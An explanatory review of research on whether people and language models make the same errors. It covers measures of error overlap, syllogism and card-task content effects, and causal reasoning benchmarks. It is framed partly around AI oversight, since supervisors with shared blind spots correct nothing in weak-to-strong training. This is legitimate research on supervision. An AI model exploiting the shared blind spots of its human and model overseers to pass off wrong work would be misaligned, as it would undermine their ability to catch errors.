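# Do people and language models make the same errors?

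## What counts as the same error, and how overlap is measured

Language models are programs, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions, write code and judge written work. Researchers in psychology and machine learning have begun to ask how much the models' mistakes overlap with people's. Psychologists want to know whether a model that makes the same reasoning errors as people is evidence about how people reason. Developers are interested because people and models now share the work of training and checking new models.

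Suppose a developer wants a model that recognises unsafe medical advice. A supervisor, which can be a person or another model, labels several thousand pieces of advice as safe or unsafe, and the developer trains a student model on those labels. Wherever the supervisor has labelled dangerous advice as safe, the student learns from a wrong label. The labels also contain the supervisor's mistakes in weak-to-strong training, where the student is more capable than its supervisor. Researchers study this arrangement because people may have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

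A second supervisor helps only on items (questions or cases that both people and models answer) where the first supervisor is wrong and the second is right. Two supervisors with the same blind spots cost twice as much and correct nothing, and their agreement can look like confirmation. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) base their case for combining human and model judgement on this point in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Differences between models seem to matter in a similar way. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that student models in weak-to-strong training gained more when they differed more from their supervisors.

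There is more than one defensible definition of "the same error", and the answers to the following three questions depend on which one is used. Do models show the reasoning biases that psychologists have documented in people? Are models unsure about the same items on which people disagree? Does a mixture of human and model supervision beat the better of the two alone?

### Four kinds of overlap

People and models can each be right half the time and still fail on entirely different items, so similar average scores are weak evidence that they make the same errors. Saying that they "make the same errors" therefore requires a stricter definition, and in practice researchers use one of four.

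The loosest sense of "same error" is a shared effect, where the same change to the items makes both people and models less accurate. One example is the content effect in logic, where a believable conclusion makes an invalid argument look valid. A joint error is an item that both people and models get wrong. It is an identical error if they also give the same wrong answer, and an equally confident error if they give that answer with the same confidence.

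These differences matter for supervision. On a joint error, neither supervisor can correct the other. If their wrong answers differ, the developer can at least see from the disagreement that the item needs a closer look. An identical error gives no such signal, but the developer can still set the item aside if one supervisor is visibly unsure. If both are equally confident in the same wrong answer, the developer has neither warning sign.

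A shared effect does not imply any of the stricter kinds. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) and compared the results with published human data. In the 2-back task, letters arrive one at a time, and the participant decides whether the current letter matches the one two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which repeat a recent letter at the wrong distance. Both people and the models wrongly answer "match" more often to lures than to ordinary letters, but this difference alone does not show that they make the same mistake.

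But the models also answered "match" to 32.8% of the ordinary non-matching letters, against 7.1% for people. Even if every human error were also a model error, about 26 of a model's 33 errors per 100 such letters would fall on letters that the person got right. The panel contained no closed models and is well behind the best systems of December 2026, so the gap may be a different size in those systems. Scale alone did not remove the gap within the panel, since the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more showed an excess of 0.35 over people, with a wide interval from 0.10 to 0.64.

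The 2-back task has only two possible answers, so two sources that are both wrong must have given the same answer, and joint errors can't be separated from identical ones. The same is true of much supervision, which also offers two options (safe or unsafe, first response better or second). When a task has more options, two sources can be wrong in different ways. *PILAPS* (2026), a test of implied meaning in English and Chinese, sorts wrong answers by type. On longer dialogues, the literal reading made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's, for all three phenomena compared and in both languages.

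Confidence is harder to compare because it can be measured in more than one way. Goel and colleagues point out that counting final answers can hide how similar or different models' probabilities are. If there are two options, models that give the first one probabilities of 49% and 51% choose different answers though they hardly differ, while models that give it 51% and 99% choose the same answer with very different confidence. A model's probabilities also don't always match the confidence it reports when asked. In *CogBattery*, the models' stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones less well than people's did, scoring 0.573 against 0.714 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers did about as well as people's reports, scoring 0.705 across the 48 models that allowed the calculation. Whether a model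 was as confident as a person in a mistake can therefore depend on which measure a researcher uses.

### Counting overlap on 100 items

Suppose two sources answer the same 100 items and each gets 30 wrong. If their errors are independent, the expected number of items both get wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9.

Excess joint error is the share of items that both sources get wrong, minus the share expected under independence. Nine joint errors give an excess of zero, and twenty give 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11. In statistical terms this is the covariance of the two sources' errors, if each item counts as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error correlation φ rescales the covariance so that its highest possible value is 1:

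φ = excess joint error ÷ √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, both 0.3 in this case. The denominator is therefore 0.21, and with twenty joint errors, φ = 0.11 ÷ 0.21, or about 0.52.

| Joint errors | Excess joint error | φ | First source's errors that the second gets right | Items that at least one source gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 | −0.43 | 30 | 100 |
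| 9 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 91 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 10 | 80 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 1 | 0 | 70 |

Both sources score 70 in every row, but the rows differ in how many errors the sources share. With nine joint errors, the second source could correct 21 of the first one's 30 mistakes, and with twenty it could correct 10. Shi and colleagues call the share of items on which the human is right and the model wrong the opportunity, and the reverse share the risk. A φ of zero still leaves nine items that both sources get wrong, so independence is a reference point rather than the best case. For comparison, the same study measured a φ of 0.41 between small panels of people and 2026 models on safety-related tasks.

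Much of the earlier literature uses a related measure called error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) developed in *Beyond accuracy* to compare people with image-recognition networks. It takes the share of items on which two sources are both right or both wrong, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides the difference by its largest possible value. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). In the case with twenty joint errors, the two sources agree on 80 of the 100 items (60 both right, 20 both wrong), and the agreement expected by chance is 58. Error consistency is therefore (80 − 58) ÷ (100 − 58), or about 0.52. This matches φ because the two measures are equal whenever the two accuracies are equal.

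*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets this number using a model in which the second source copies the first one's result on some share of the items and answers independently on the rest. If the two sources are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share copied. A value of 0.52 therefore corresponds to a second supervisor who copies the first on about half the items.

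Neither φ nor error consistency depends on which wrong answer a source gave. Xu and Bikakis (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, proposed a measure that does, called misclassification agreement. The simplest version, which Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, is the share of jointly missed items on which the two sources gave the same wrong answer. If a question has four options and the three wrong ones are equally attractive, two independent sources would match by chance on about a third of their joint errors.

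Kim and colleagues compared models with one another and found much more agreement than chance would produce. On Helm, a public leaderboard with four-option questions, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the items that both missed. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average rate across 349 models was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

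Wrong options are rarely equally attractive, however. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of nonverbal social reasoning in early childhood, includes questions with one wrong option written by an expert and two generated by a model. When the tested models answered wrongly, they chose the expert's option 22.1% of the time and each generated one about 39% of the time. Two sources that drew independently from those shares would match on roughly 35% of joint errors, barely more than the third expected if all three options were equally attractive. But these averages can hide individual questions with one very tempting option. If one option attracts 80% of the errors on a question and the other two attract 10% each, independent sources match 66% of the time. Two sources could therefore match at a rate of 0.60 simply because they find the same options tempting. The reason for the match doesn't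 matter to a developer with two supervisors, since both endorse the same wrong answer either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to infer that two sources reason alike.

### What distorts the measures

When a model is highly accurate, it makes few errors that could overlap with people's. If people are right on 70 of 100 items and a model is right on 95, they can share at most 5 errors. Even if they share all 5, φ is only 0.35 and error consistency only 0.22. Klein and colleagues prove that error consistency is exactly zero when only one source is perfect and undefined when both are. As of December 2026, the best models are close to perfect on many benchmarks, so a low φ between people and such a model may reflect little more than the model's low error rate.

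Geirhos and colleagues found error consistency near zero between people and image networks on two of their sets of altered images, and took it as a sign of very different strategies. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of that low figure to the large difference in accuracy between people and the networks. But when Klein and colleagues recalculated later data of the same kind with confidence intervals, the gap between people and machines held up, while many reported differences between networks did not. Their simulations also show that such work needs many items. With 400 items, a 95% interval still spanned about 0.2, and a study with only 100 could not reliably tell an error consistency of 0.5 from one of 0.4.

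Researchers usually make overlap measurable by choosing harder items. Klein and colleagues recommend items that people get right half the time, because error consistency then still measures the share of copied results, whatever the model's accuracy. Shi and colleagues used only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. Results from such selected hard cases may not apply to a supervisor's ordinary workload.

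Items that are hard for everyone produce overlap without any deeper similarity between the sources. In the 100-item example, suppose that 50 items are easy, with each source wrong on a tenth of them, and 50 are hard, with each wrong on half. Each source still scores 70. Errors are independent within each group, yet the expected number of joint errors is 0.5 + 12.5 = 13, and φ is 0.19.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines how much this matters for comparisons between models, using data from the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. Jo and colleagues fitted a standard psychometric model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the source's ability and the item's difficulty. Once the baseline included difficulty, the apparent excess correlation shrank substantially, and some of it turned slightly negative.

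In their second experiment, by contrast, Jo and colleagues found that when they fitted OpenAI's models alone, the excess correlation among them was indistinguishable from noise. It grew as they added other developers' models. The difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so in a narrow population of models, a shared weakness looks the same as a hard item. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

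The right baseline therefore seems to depend on the purpose. For someone choosing a second supervisor, a plain count of joint errors is enough, because a hard item that both supervisors get wrong ends up with a wrong label regardless of the reason. A claim that people and models share a way of reasoning needs the stricter baseline, which accounts for item difficulty, and a set of sources varied enough to estimate that difficulty.

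Human answers are also noisy. A person who misses an item through inattention may get it right a few minutes later, and such slips lower the measured overlap with a model. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 142 people on everyday causal reasoning, and they were right only 71% of the time. To see how stable such errors were, the researchers recruited another 70 people and, later in the session, repeated the items that each had missed. Accuracy on the first and second presentations correlated at 0.60, so many of the errors were stable, though far from all. By the usual rule in psychometrics, a human score with a reliability of 0.60 cannot be expected to correlate above √0.60, about 0.77, with any model's score, however human-like the model. Agreement between people also sets a practical ceiling on overlap with a model. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) measured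 this agreement for object recognition in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, and no network in their comparison approached it.

Averaging reduces noise, but it can also change what the number measures. Studdiford and Lupyan found that gemma-4-12b's correlation with human accuracy was 0.89 across categories of problem, but only moderate across individual items within a category. The higher correlation shows that the same kinds of problem are hard for people and the model, which is much closer to a shared effect than to joint errors.

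Panel size can also distort comparisons when human answers are scored by plurality vote. Shi and colleagues scored answers this way, and on one dataset leftover data gave the unassisted group 7.26 responses per question, compared with about 3.15 for the groups with AI assistance. The unassisted group's votes were more accurate only because its panel was larger, which reversed the apparent effect of the assistance until the researchers removed the extra responses.

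Answer formats create differences unrelated to judgement. In the same study, a program that extracted answers to true-or-false items accepted only one layout, such as "1: TRUE", and silently discarded answers typed as "1. TRUE". It lost 25.8% of the unassisted answers that way, but only 0.08% of those from one assisted group, whose interface constrained what people could type. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a model's answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a rope tension as P/(3√6), and the automatic grader awarded no credit, although the reference answer, (√6/18)P, is equal.

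People and models may also work under different conditions. The models in *CogBattery* could reread every earlier letter in the 2-back task, whereas people in the original study had to remember them, and nobody tested people on the text version. Many models write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer, and developers train reasoning models to write a long one. Only three of the 54 models did this, and they were the only ones that told true matches from lures better than people did. A model that answers immediately can make quite different errors from one that reasons first, so a comparison with people is hard to interpret unless we know which kind of model was used and how long the people had to answer.

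The answer key used for scoring may contain mistakes. If two sources answer all 100 items correctly but the key is wrong on five, both are marked wrong on the same five items, with identical answers, and φ is 1 even though neither made an error. When the key comes from human experts, a mistake in it can also hide a human error, because the expert's wrong answer counts as correct and the model's correct answer counts as a mistake.

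An error in the reference solution can make a model's correct answer look wrong, as happened in October 2026 with *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). It collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with solutions from the specialists who contributed them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in each of those cases the corrected solution agreed with the model. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, and no other model solved the remaining problem. An overlap study run before the corrections would have recorded several items as correct for the human and wrong for the model when the reverse was true.

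For strong models, faults in the benchmark or its grader may account for most of the apparent errors. Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to review questions on which graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 cases were due to such faults, and 4 were errors by the model. These proportions apply to the apparent failures of one strong model, not to the benchmarks as a whole.

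Faulty answer keys explain less of the error that weaker models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 models on rough numerical estimates and flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong. Removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so the key was not the main source of their shared error. This is expected, because weaker models make more errors and the same faulty key can account for a smaller share of them. If 5 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong, they can account for at most a sixth of the errors of a person or model that scores 70, but for all the errors of one that scores 95.

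## Content effects in logical reasoning

Logic problems are convenient for finding shared errors because the correct answer depends only on an argument's form. Researchers can change what an argument is about, keep its form the same, and measure any change in people's and models' accuracy, which is called a content effect.

Much of this research uses syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives this example: all students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. People often judge this argument valid, but it isn't, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. If "are professors" replaces "write essays", the conclusion becomes that some students are professors. People are much less likely to accept this second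 argument, although it has the same form and is also invalid.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, so a valid argument can have an absurd conclusion. For example, if all birds are mammals and all robins are birds, it follows that all robins are mammals. Judging validity by whether the conclusion is believable gives the right answer when a valid argument has a believable conclusion or an invalid argument has an unbelievable one. It gives the wrong answer for the other two combinations, which are called conflict items.

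In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people to judge arguments of this sort. According to a summary by Lampinen and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker. People's belief bias therefore seems to consist mostly of accepting invalid arguments for things they already believe.

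Peter Wason's card task, published in 1968, tests reasoning about rules. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over the D and the 7, because only a D paired with something other than a 3 would break it. The 3 doesn't need checking, since the rule allows any letter behind it. Most of Wason's participants chose the D, but they were much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. In versions like this, fewer than 10% of people pick exactly the right two cards, according to the summary in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026). Even academic mathematicians have scored below 50%.

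The same problem becomes much easier with a familiar rule. Suppose the cards stand for people in a bar and show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Many more people now see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is identical.

### The first matched comparison

Lampinen and colleagues first posted their study in 2022, then collected the human data in 2023 for the version published in 2024. They wrote new items so that the answers would be less likely to appear in the models' training data. They gave the same items to people in the UK, each of whom answered one question from each of three tasks. The first group had 625 people. A later group of 360 was offered a bonus for solving the card problem, but the bonus made no significant difference.

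The five models were Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 tuned to follow instructions (Flan-PaLM 2), and GPT-3.5. All are now several generations old. None wrote a chain of thought. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers and counted the one whose probability the question had raised most as the model's answer. On the easiest task, they used the most probable answer instead.

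The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." with one of two options. People and models were both highly accurate, and the researchers detected no content effect on accuracy in either.

People and all five models judged syllogisms more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. Like people, the larger PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 erred mainly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The other two models did not show this pattern, and judged arguments more by their content than by their validity.

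The card task was hard for both people and models. Participants had to pick exactly two cards, so a random guess had a one in six chance of being right. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance, but the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance with realistic rules. Realistic rules clearly helped people and three of the five models, and the evidence for the other two was marginal. The models were generally more accurate than the people.

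So far this is only a shared effect, the loosest kind of overlap. Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether people and models found the same items hard by comparing their accuracy on each item, controlling for condition. Human and model accuracy were still related on both the sentence completions (t = 3.49, with 832 degrees of freedom) and the syllogisms (t = 4.98, with 345). If these figures come from ordinary regressions, they correspond to partial correlations of about 0.12 and 0.26. These correlations are weak, but each person answered only one syllogism, and noise in the human scores probably hides part of the overlap.

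The study also compared the models' confidence with how long people took to answer. It measured confidence as the difference between the scores of a model's top two answers, where each score was the answer's log probability, corrected for how likely the answer was to begin with. On sentence completions and syllogisms, models tended to be less confident on items that took people longer, even after the researchers controlled for condition and correctness. But the same conversion gives correlations of only about −0.13 and −0.11, and the card task showed no detectable relationship. Response time is also an indirect sign of confidence, so these results do not show that people and models are equally confident in the same mistakes.

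### Different wrong cards

Unlike a choice between "valid" and "invalid", the card task leaves room for different wrong answers, since there are five wrong pairs of cards.

People and models tended to choose different wrong cards. In the example of the D and 3 rule, people mostly picked D and 3, the two cards the rule names, which psychologists call matching bias. People also chose the two letters or the two numbers surprisingly often. Models made both errors less often than people did, but more often combined the irrelevant F with one of the numbers.

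People and models share a content effect but still make different errors, which is good news for a developer because the disagreement is visible. The size of the difference is uncertain for two reasons. The models' errors depended somewhat on how the researchers scored the answers, and in some cases looked more like people's errors without the correction for how likely an answer was to begin with. People also clicked on cards one at a time and could change their minds, while the models had to give both cards at once.

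Abe and colleagues tested nine newer open-weight models, four of them reasoning models, on the card task. Their 160 problems included negated rules, which can separate matching bias from confirmation bias, a tendency to look for cases that fit the rule. Suppose the rule is that a card with an odd number on one side does *not* have a capital letter on the other. A card showing a capital could break this rule, so it is worth turning over. People tend to pick the odd number and the capital with or without the "not", so they happen to be right here. They seem to be choosing the cards that the rule mentions, regardless of what it says about them.

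The card that satisfies the "then" part of a rule, like the 3 in Wason's version, can be used to test models for the same matching bias. Turning it over is always a mistake, but affirmative rules name this card and negated rules don't, so matching bias predicts more of these mistakes on affirmative rules. On arbitrary rules, all five non-reasoning models fit this prediction. Gemma 3 27B, for example, picked the card on 70% of the problems where the rule named it and on 2.5% of those where it did not.

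All four reasoning models showed the opposite pattern, picking the useless card less often when the rule named it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b picked it 5% of the time when the rule named it and 25% of the time when it did not. Each percentage is based on only 40 problems, and for two of the four models the difference was five points or less. Abe and colleagues conclude that matching bias describes the models' errors better than confirmation bias does, and they treat these results as an exception. But the exception is important for a comparison with people, because the stronger models' errors look less human.

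The same reasoning models still showed a content effect. gpt-oss-120b solved every problem about what someone must or must not do, but only 70% of those with arbitrary rules. Under every prompt, all nine models did better on rules about obligations than on arbitrary rules, by 5 to 45 points. The researchers relied on published findings about people and did not test anyone on the new problems, so it remains unknown whether people and the models get the same problems wrong.

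### A score for the content effect

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, defined a single score that makes it easier to compare models. They tested ten open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 384 syllogisms. Each model judged the syllogisms twice, once with a direct answer and once after a chain of thought. The score is

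CE = ½ × [(A(valid, believable) − A(valid, unbelievable)) + (A(invalid, unbelievable) − A(invalid, believable))]

where A is the accuracy on that kind of item. A score of 0 means that believability makes no difference on average, and 1 means that the model judges arguments by believability alone. A negative score means that the model does better when belief points the wrong way.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
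|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| CE calculated from these rows | 0.348 | 0.095 | 0.213 | 0.018 |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, believability changed its accuracy by 39.1 points on valid arguments (100.0 − 60.9) and 30.5 points on invalid ones (98.0 − 67.5). The average is 34.8 points, or a content effect (CE) of 0.348. The published chain-of-thought scores, 0.096 and 0.014, differ slightly from those calculated from the accuracies, but not enough to matter.

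CE averages over two kinds of mistake, so a person and one of these models could both show a strong content effect and still fail on largely different items. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-14B rejected 39% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but accepted only 9% of the invalid ones with believable conclusions. Seven of the ten models had their lowest direct-answer accuracy on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. The people in the 1983 study accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than they rejected valid ones with unbelievable conclusions.

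This comparison is suggestive at best, since nobody gave these 384 syllogisms to people. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, and some of the premises were as odd as "All canines are cats", so some models may have been reacting to the premises rather than the conclusion.

### Fewer errors, or different ones?

Chain of thought reduced CE in nine of the ten models. The exception was Qwen3-32B, whose initial score was the lowest and barely changed, from 0.063 to 0.064. Bertolazzi and colleagues describe the bias as almost eliminated in Qwen2.5-32B, whose score fell by nearly three quarters.

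But CE is a difference between accuracies, so it tends to shrink whenever a model makes fewer errors, even if the remaining errors are of the same kind. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the error counts for Qwen2.5-32B on the 384 syllogisms. When it answered directly, the model made 75 errors, 73 of them on conflict items, where belief favors the wrong answer. Chain of thought cut the errors by about 70%, to 23, and 22 of those were still on conflict items.

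With chain of thought, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-32B were almost equally accurate, averaging 94.7% and 94.6% over the four kinds of item, but only Qwen's errors still followed belief. Gemma's content effect (CE) was −0.006, and it wrongly accepted about 10% of invalid arguments whether or not their conclusions were believable.

As a rough illustration of how a person and a model might correct each other's errors, suppose the person accepts 90% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, as in the 1983 study. The test set has 120 such arguments, so the person would get 108 wrong. Qwen2.5-32B with chain of thought got only 16 wrong, so it would correct at least 92 of the person's mistakes. If the person's errors were spread evenly over the 120 arguments, the person would correct only one or two of the model's 16.

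For models that reason before answering, the drop in CE is good evidence that they share fewer errors with people in total, but weak evidence about the errors they still make. These results may understate what longer reasoning can do, because the researchers told the Qwen3 models to keep their thinking concise.

The effect of chain of thought also varies by task. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found reasoning models no less biased than matched non-reasoning models on a set of judgement biases. In logic, the results are mixed for normative reasoning, which concerns what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on inferences such as from "you are not permitted to litter" to "it is mandatory not to litter". On these one-premise inferences, asking for a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's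 overall accuracy only from 84.2% to 85.3%, and lowered that of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 82.5% to 78.6%. It helped GPT-4o more on normative syllogisms, where accuracy rose from 78.3% to 85.9%. The models sometimes made a mistake in an intermediate step and carried it through to the answer.

The content effect also varied between models. When GPT-4o answered one-premise problems directly, it got 94.0% right if they fitted common sense and 72.3% if they conflicted with it. Phi-4 did better on the problems that conflicted with common sense (88.0%) than on those that fitted it (75.9%). On normative syllogisms, GPT-4o's gap was only about four points, and Llama 3.3 70B had none. Ozeki and colleagues broke down accuracy by content only for direct answers, so their results don't show whether chain of thought narrowed GPT-4o's gap.

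Some of the errors in this study depend on whose judgement sets the standard. In standard deontic logic, the usual formal theory of obligation, "you must tell the truth" implies "you must tell the truth or lie", because anything that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Most people find this inference strange, and the researchers used that intuition as the reference answer. The models tended to accept the inference, so they were marked wrong for agreeing with formal logic. In another case, the reference answer was that "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected this because "can choose to" suggests that taking care of your health is optional, and many people would read it the same way.

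### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval-2026 Task 11 was a public competition in early 2026 to build systems that judge syllogisms by form and ignore content. Its simplest part used English syllogisms. Other parts added irrelevant premises or extended the task to twelve languages.

Several teams did well by removing an argument's content before judging it. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) converted each syllogism to a formal pattern and looked it up in a table of the 24 valid patterns, scoring perfectly on the simplest part of the task. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small Qwen model on arguments with abstract placeholders instead of real things and reached 96.3% accuracy. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that rewriting arguments as abstract structures greatly reduced content effects.

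Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters to translate each sentence into formal logic, and then a theorem prover to decide whether the conclusion followed. This system was right on 95.8% of 500 practice items. When the same model judged the arguments by itself, it was right on 84.2% and showed a much larger content effect. On the official test, the full system scored 95.3% and placed 19th out of 35.

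These systems show that engineers can largely remove the content effect from syllogisms, at least when they know in advance that the input will be a syllogism. We learn less from them about the errors of ordinary models, partly because of how the competition measured the effect. Its formula averages in the accuracy gap between valid and invalid arguments, so a system that calls too many arguments invalid gets a high "content effect" even if it ignores content.

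*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes a system with one version that relied entirely on a formal solver after a language model had extracted the structure of each argument. Extraction mistakes made this version reject about half of the valid arguments. Its accuracy on valid arguments was 50.5% when the conclusion was believable and 53.9% when it was unbelievable. On invalid arguments, its accuracy was 98.0% and 97.2%. Believability therefore hardly affected accuracy, and the Bertolazzi formula gives a CE of about −0.02. The same version scored 26.3 on the competition's formula, which runs from 0 to 100.

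The competition's formula also ignores the direction of each difference, so random variation can only push the score up. Kartáč and colleagues worked out the score to expect from a system with no content effect at all. If its accuracy is a and there are N items of each kind, the expected score is approximately

200 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ (πN))

The English test had about 48 items of each kind. At 95% accuracy the formula gives about 3.5, slightly more than the 3.2 that their own system received. They simulated unbiased systems on the same test and found that only four submissions had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce.

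Akinfaderin and Diallo found that Llama 4 Maverick's content effect rose from 3.8 to 10.1 when the worked examples in its prompt included step-by-step reasoning. This is weak evidence against chain of thought, because the comparison used the competition's formula and a single sample of 200 items, which makes it hard to say how much of the increase came from believability.

Akinfaderin and Diallo's main system took a majority vote among five combinations of model and prompt, and used the solver only when the vote split three to two, which happened on 76 of 960 syllogisms. The solver's answer replaced the majority's in 30 of these cases and was correct in 19 of the 30. Disagreement was therefore a somewhat useful warning sign, but it could not flag cases where all five combinations agreed on a wrong answer. Akinfaderin and Diallo report that this happened on syllogisms with a strong content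 effect.

The answer key can be wrong even in formal logic. Kartáč and colleagues checked their system's 21 apparent errors on the practice items and found that 10 came from incorrect labels, 9 came from differences between Aristotle's logic and modern logic, and only 2 were clear mistakes by the system. In one mislabelled item, the premises are that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and the conclusion is that no bird can fly. The argument is valid but was labelled invalid. Belief bias would produce this mistake, although one example can't show what caused it. The organisers seem to have corrected this kind of error in the final test.

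### Newer models

None of these syllogism and card studies included the strongest models of 2026. The closest test of a more recent model is *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for how models revise their conclusions given new information. It measures confirmation bias more broadly than the card studies do, as a tendency to update less well when new evidence conflicts with a prior belief.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a bias score of 0.94 on problems about general rules with exceptions, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.67. On structurally simpler problems about what a thing inherits from its category, GPT-5.1 scored 0.25 and GPT-5-mini scored practically zero. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B, in line with the results for syllogisms.

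Revising a belief is a different task from judging validity, so these scores don't show how GPT-5.1 would do on a syllogism. They do suggest that prior beliefs can still mislead a fairly recent model when a problem involves conflicting sources or a chain of exceptions. On short syllogisms, models that reason before answering make so few mistakes that there is little to compare with human errors. Longer arguments, where people and models both still make enough mistakes to compare, are probably the better place to look for shared errors in the strongest models.

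## Whether models fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong answers

A content effect is an average, so it doesn't show whether people and models miss the same questions. To find out, researchers have to compare answers question by question, preferably on tasks where both still make many mistakes.

### Everyday cause and effect

Studdiford and Lupyan found a fairly close match between people and models on questions about everyday cause and effect. In one, some soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader decides whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The 433 questions covered 11 categories, including changes to objects, movements and compass directions. Some asked for the outcome of an event and others for its cause. Each of the 142 people answered 55 questions, and the researchers gave all 433 to 46 models.

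The 0.89 correlation described earlier, between human accuracy and gemma-4-12b's results, comes from 22 averages, one for each category and question format. People were right 92% of the time when an action changed an object in the expected way, and 79% when a small difference in wording meant it did not. They were right on 64% of questions about the compass direction of a distant place such as Milwaukee, and 58% when the landmark was a nearby object such as a painting. gemma-4-12b also did worse on the second kind of question in each pair.

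Changing a single word could cause an error. People and models correctly answer that soup on the stove will get warmer, but they often give the same answer when the soup is on the table, where it will get colder. A follow-up kept the scene and changed only the food or drink. In that test, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

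An item that 99% of people miss is a slightly odd test of reasoning, because readers may assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. In that case, people and models share an interpretation of the story more than a failure of logic. Either way, both would give the wrong label to a developer whose reference answer is "colder".

The match was weaker on single questions. Over 96 variants like the coffee and the stew, the correlation between gemma-4-12b's results and people's was only 0.40. On the main set, across the 42 open-weight models, human accuracy within each category and format was about 3 percentage points higher when a model's preference for the right answer was one standard deviation stronger. The published coefficients imply a difference of about 5 points for questions where an action moves an object, and close to zero for compass directions involving a single landmark.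 These estimates are noisy because each question had only about 18 human answers (142 × 55 ÷ 433), so the true relationship is probably somewhat stronger.

That noise doesn't mean people were simply not paying attention. In the repeat test described earlier, missing a question once multiplied the odds of missing it again by 3.84, and participants justified their answers in writing the second time.

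The more accurate models predicted human accuracy less well. gemma-4-12b fitted the human data best but answered only 61% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both well above the human average. Their weaker match with people is partly because they made fewer errors that could overlap with people's. DeepSeek-R1 still tended to write longer reasoning on questions that people found hard, even after the researchers controlled for category and format. The relationship was small, but it suggests that the same questions can be harder for a model even when it answers them correctly.

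Studdiford and Lupyan went on to look inside the models for the cause of the match. Their questions had only two options, so only tests with more options can show whether people and models would choose the same mistake from several.

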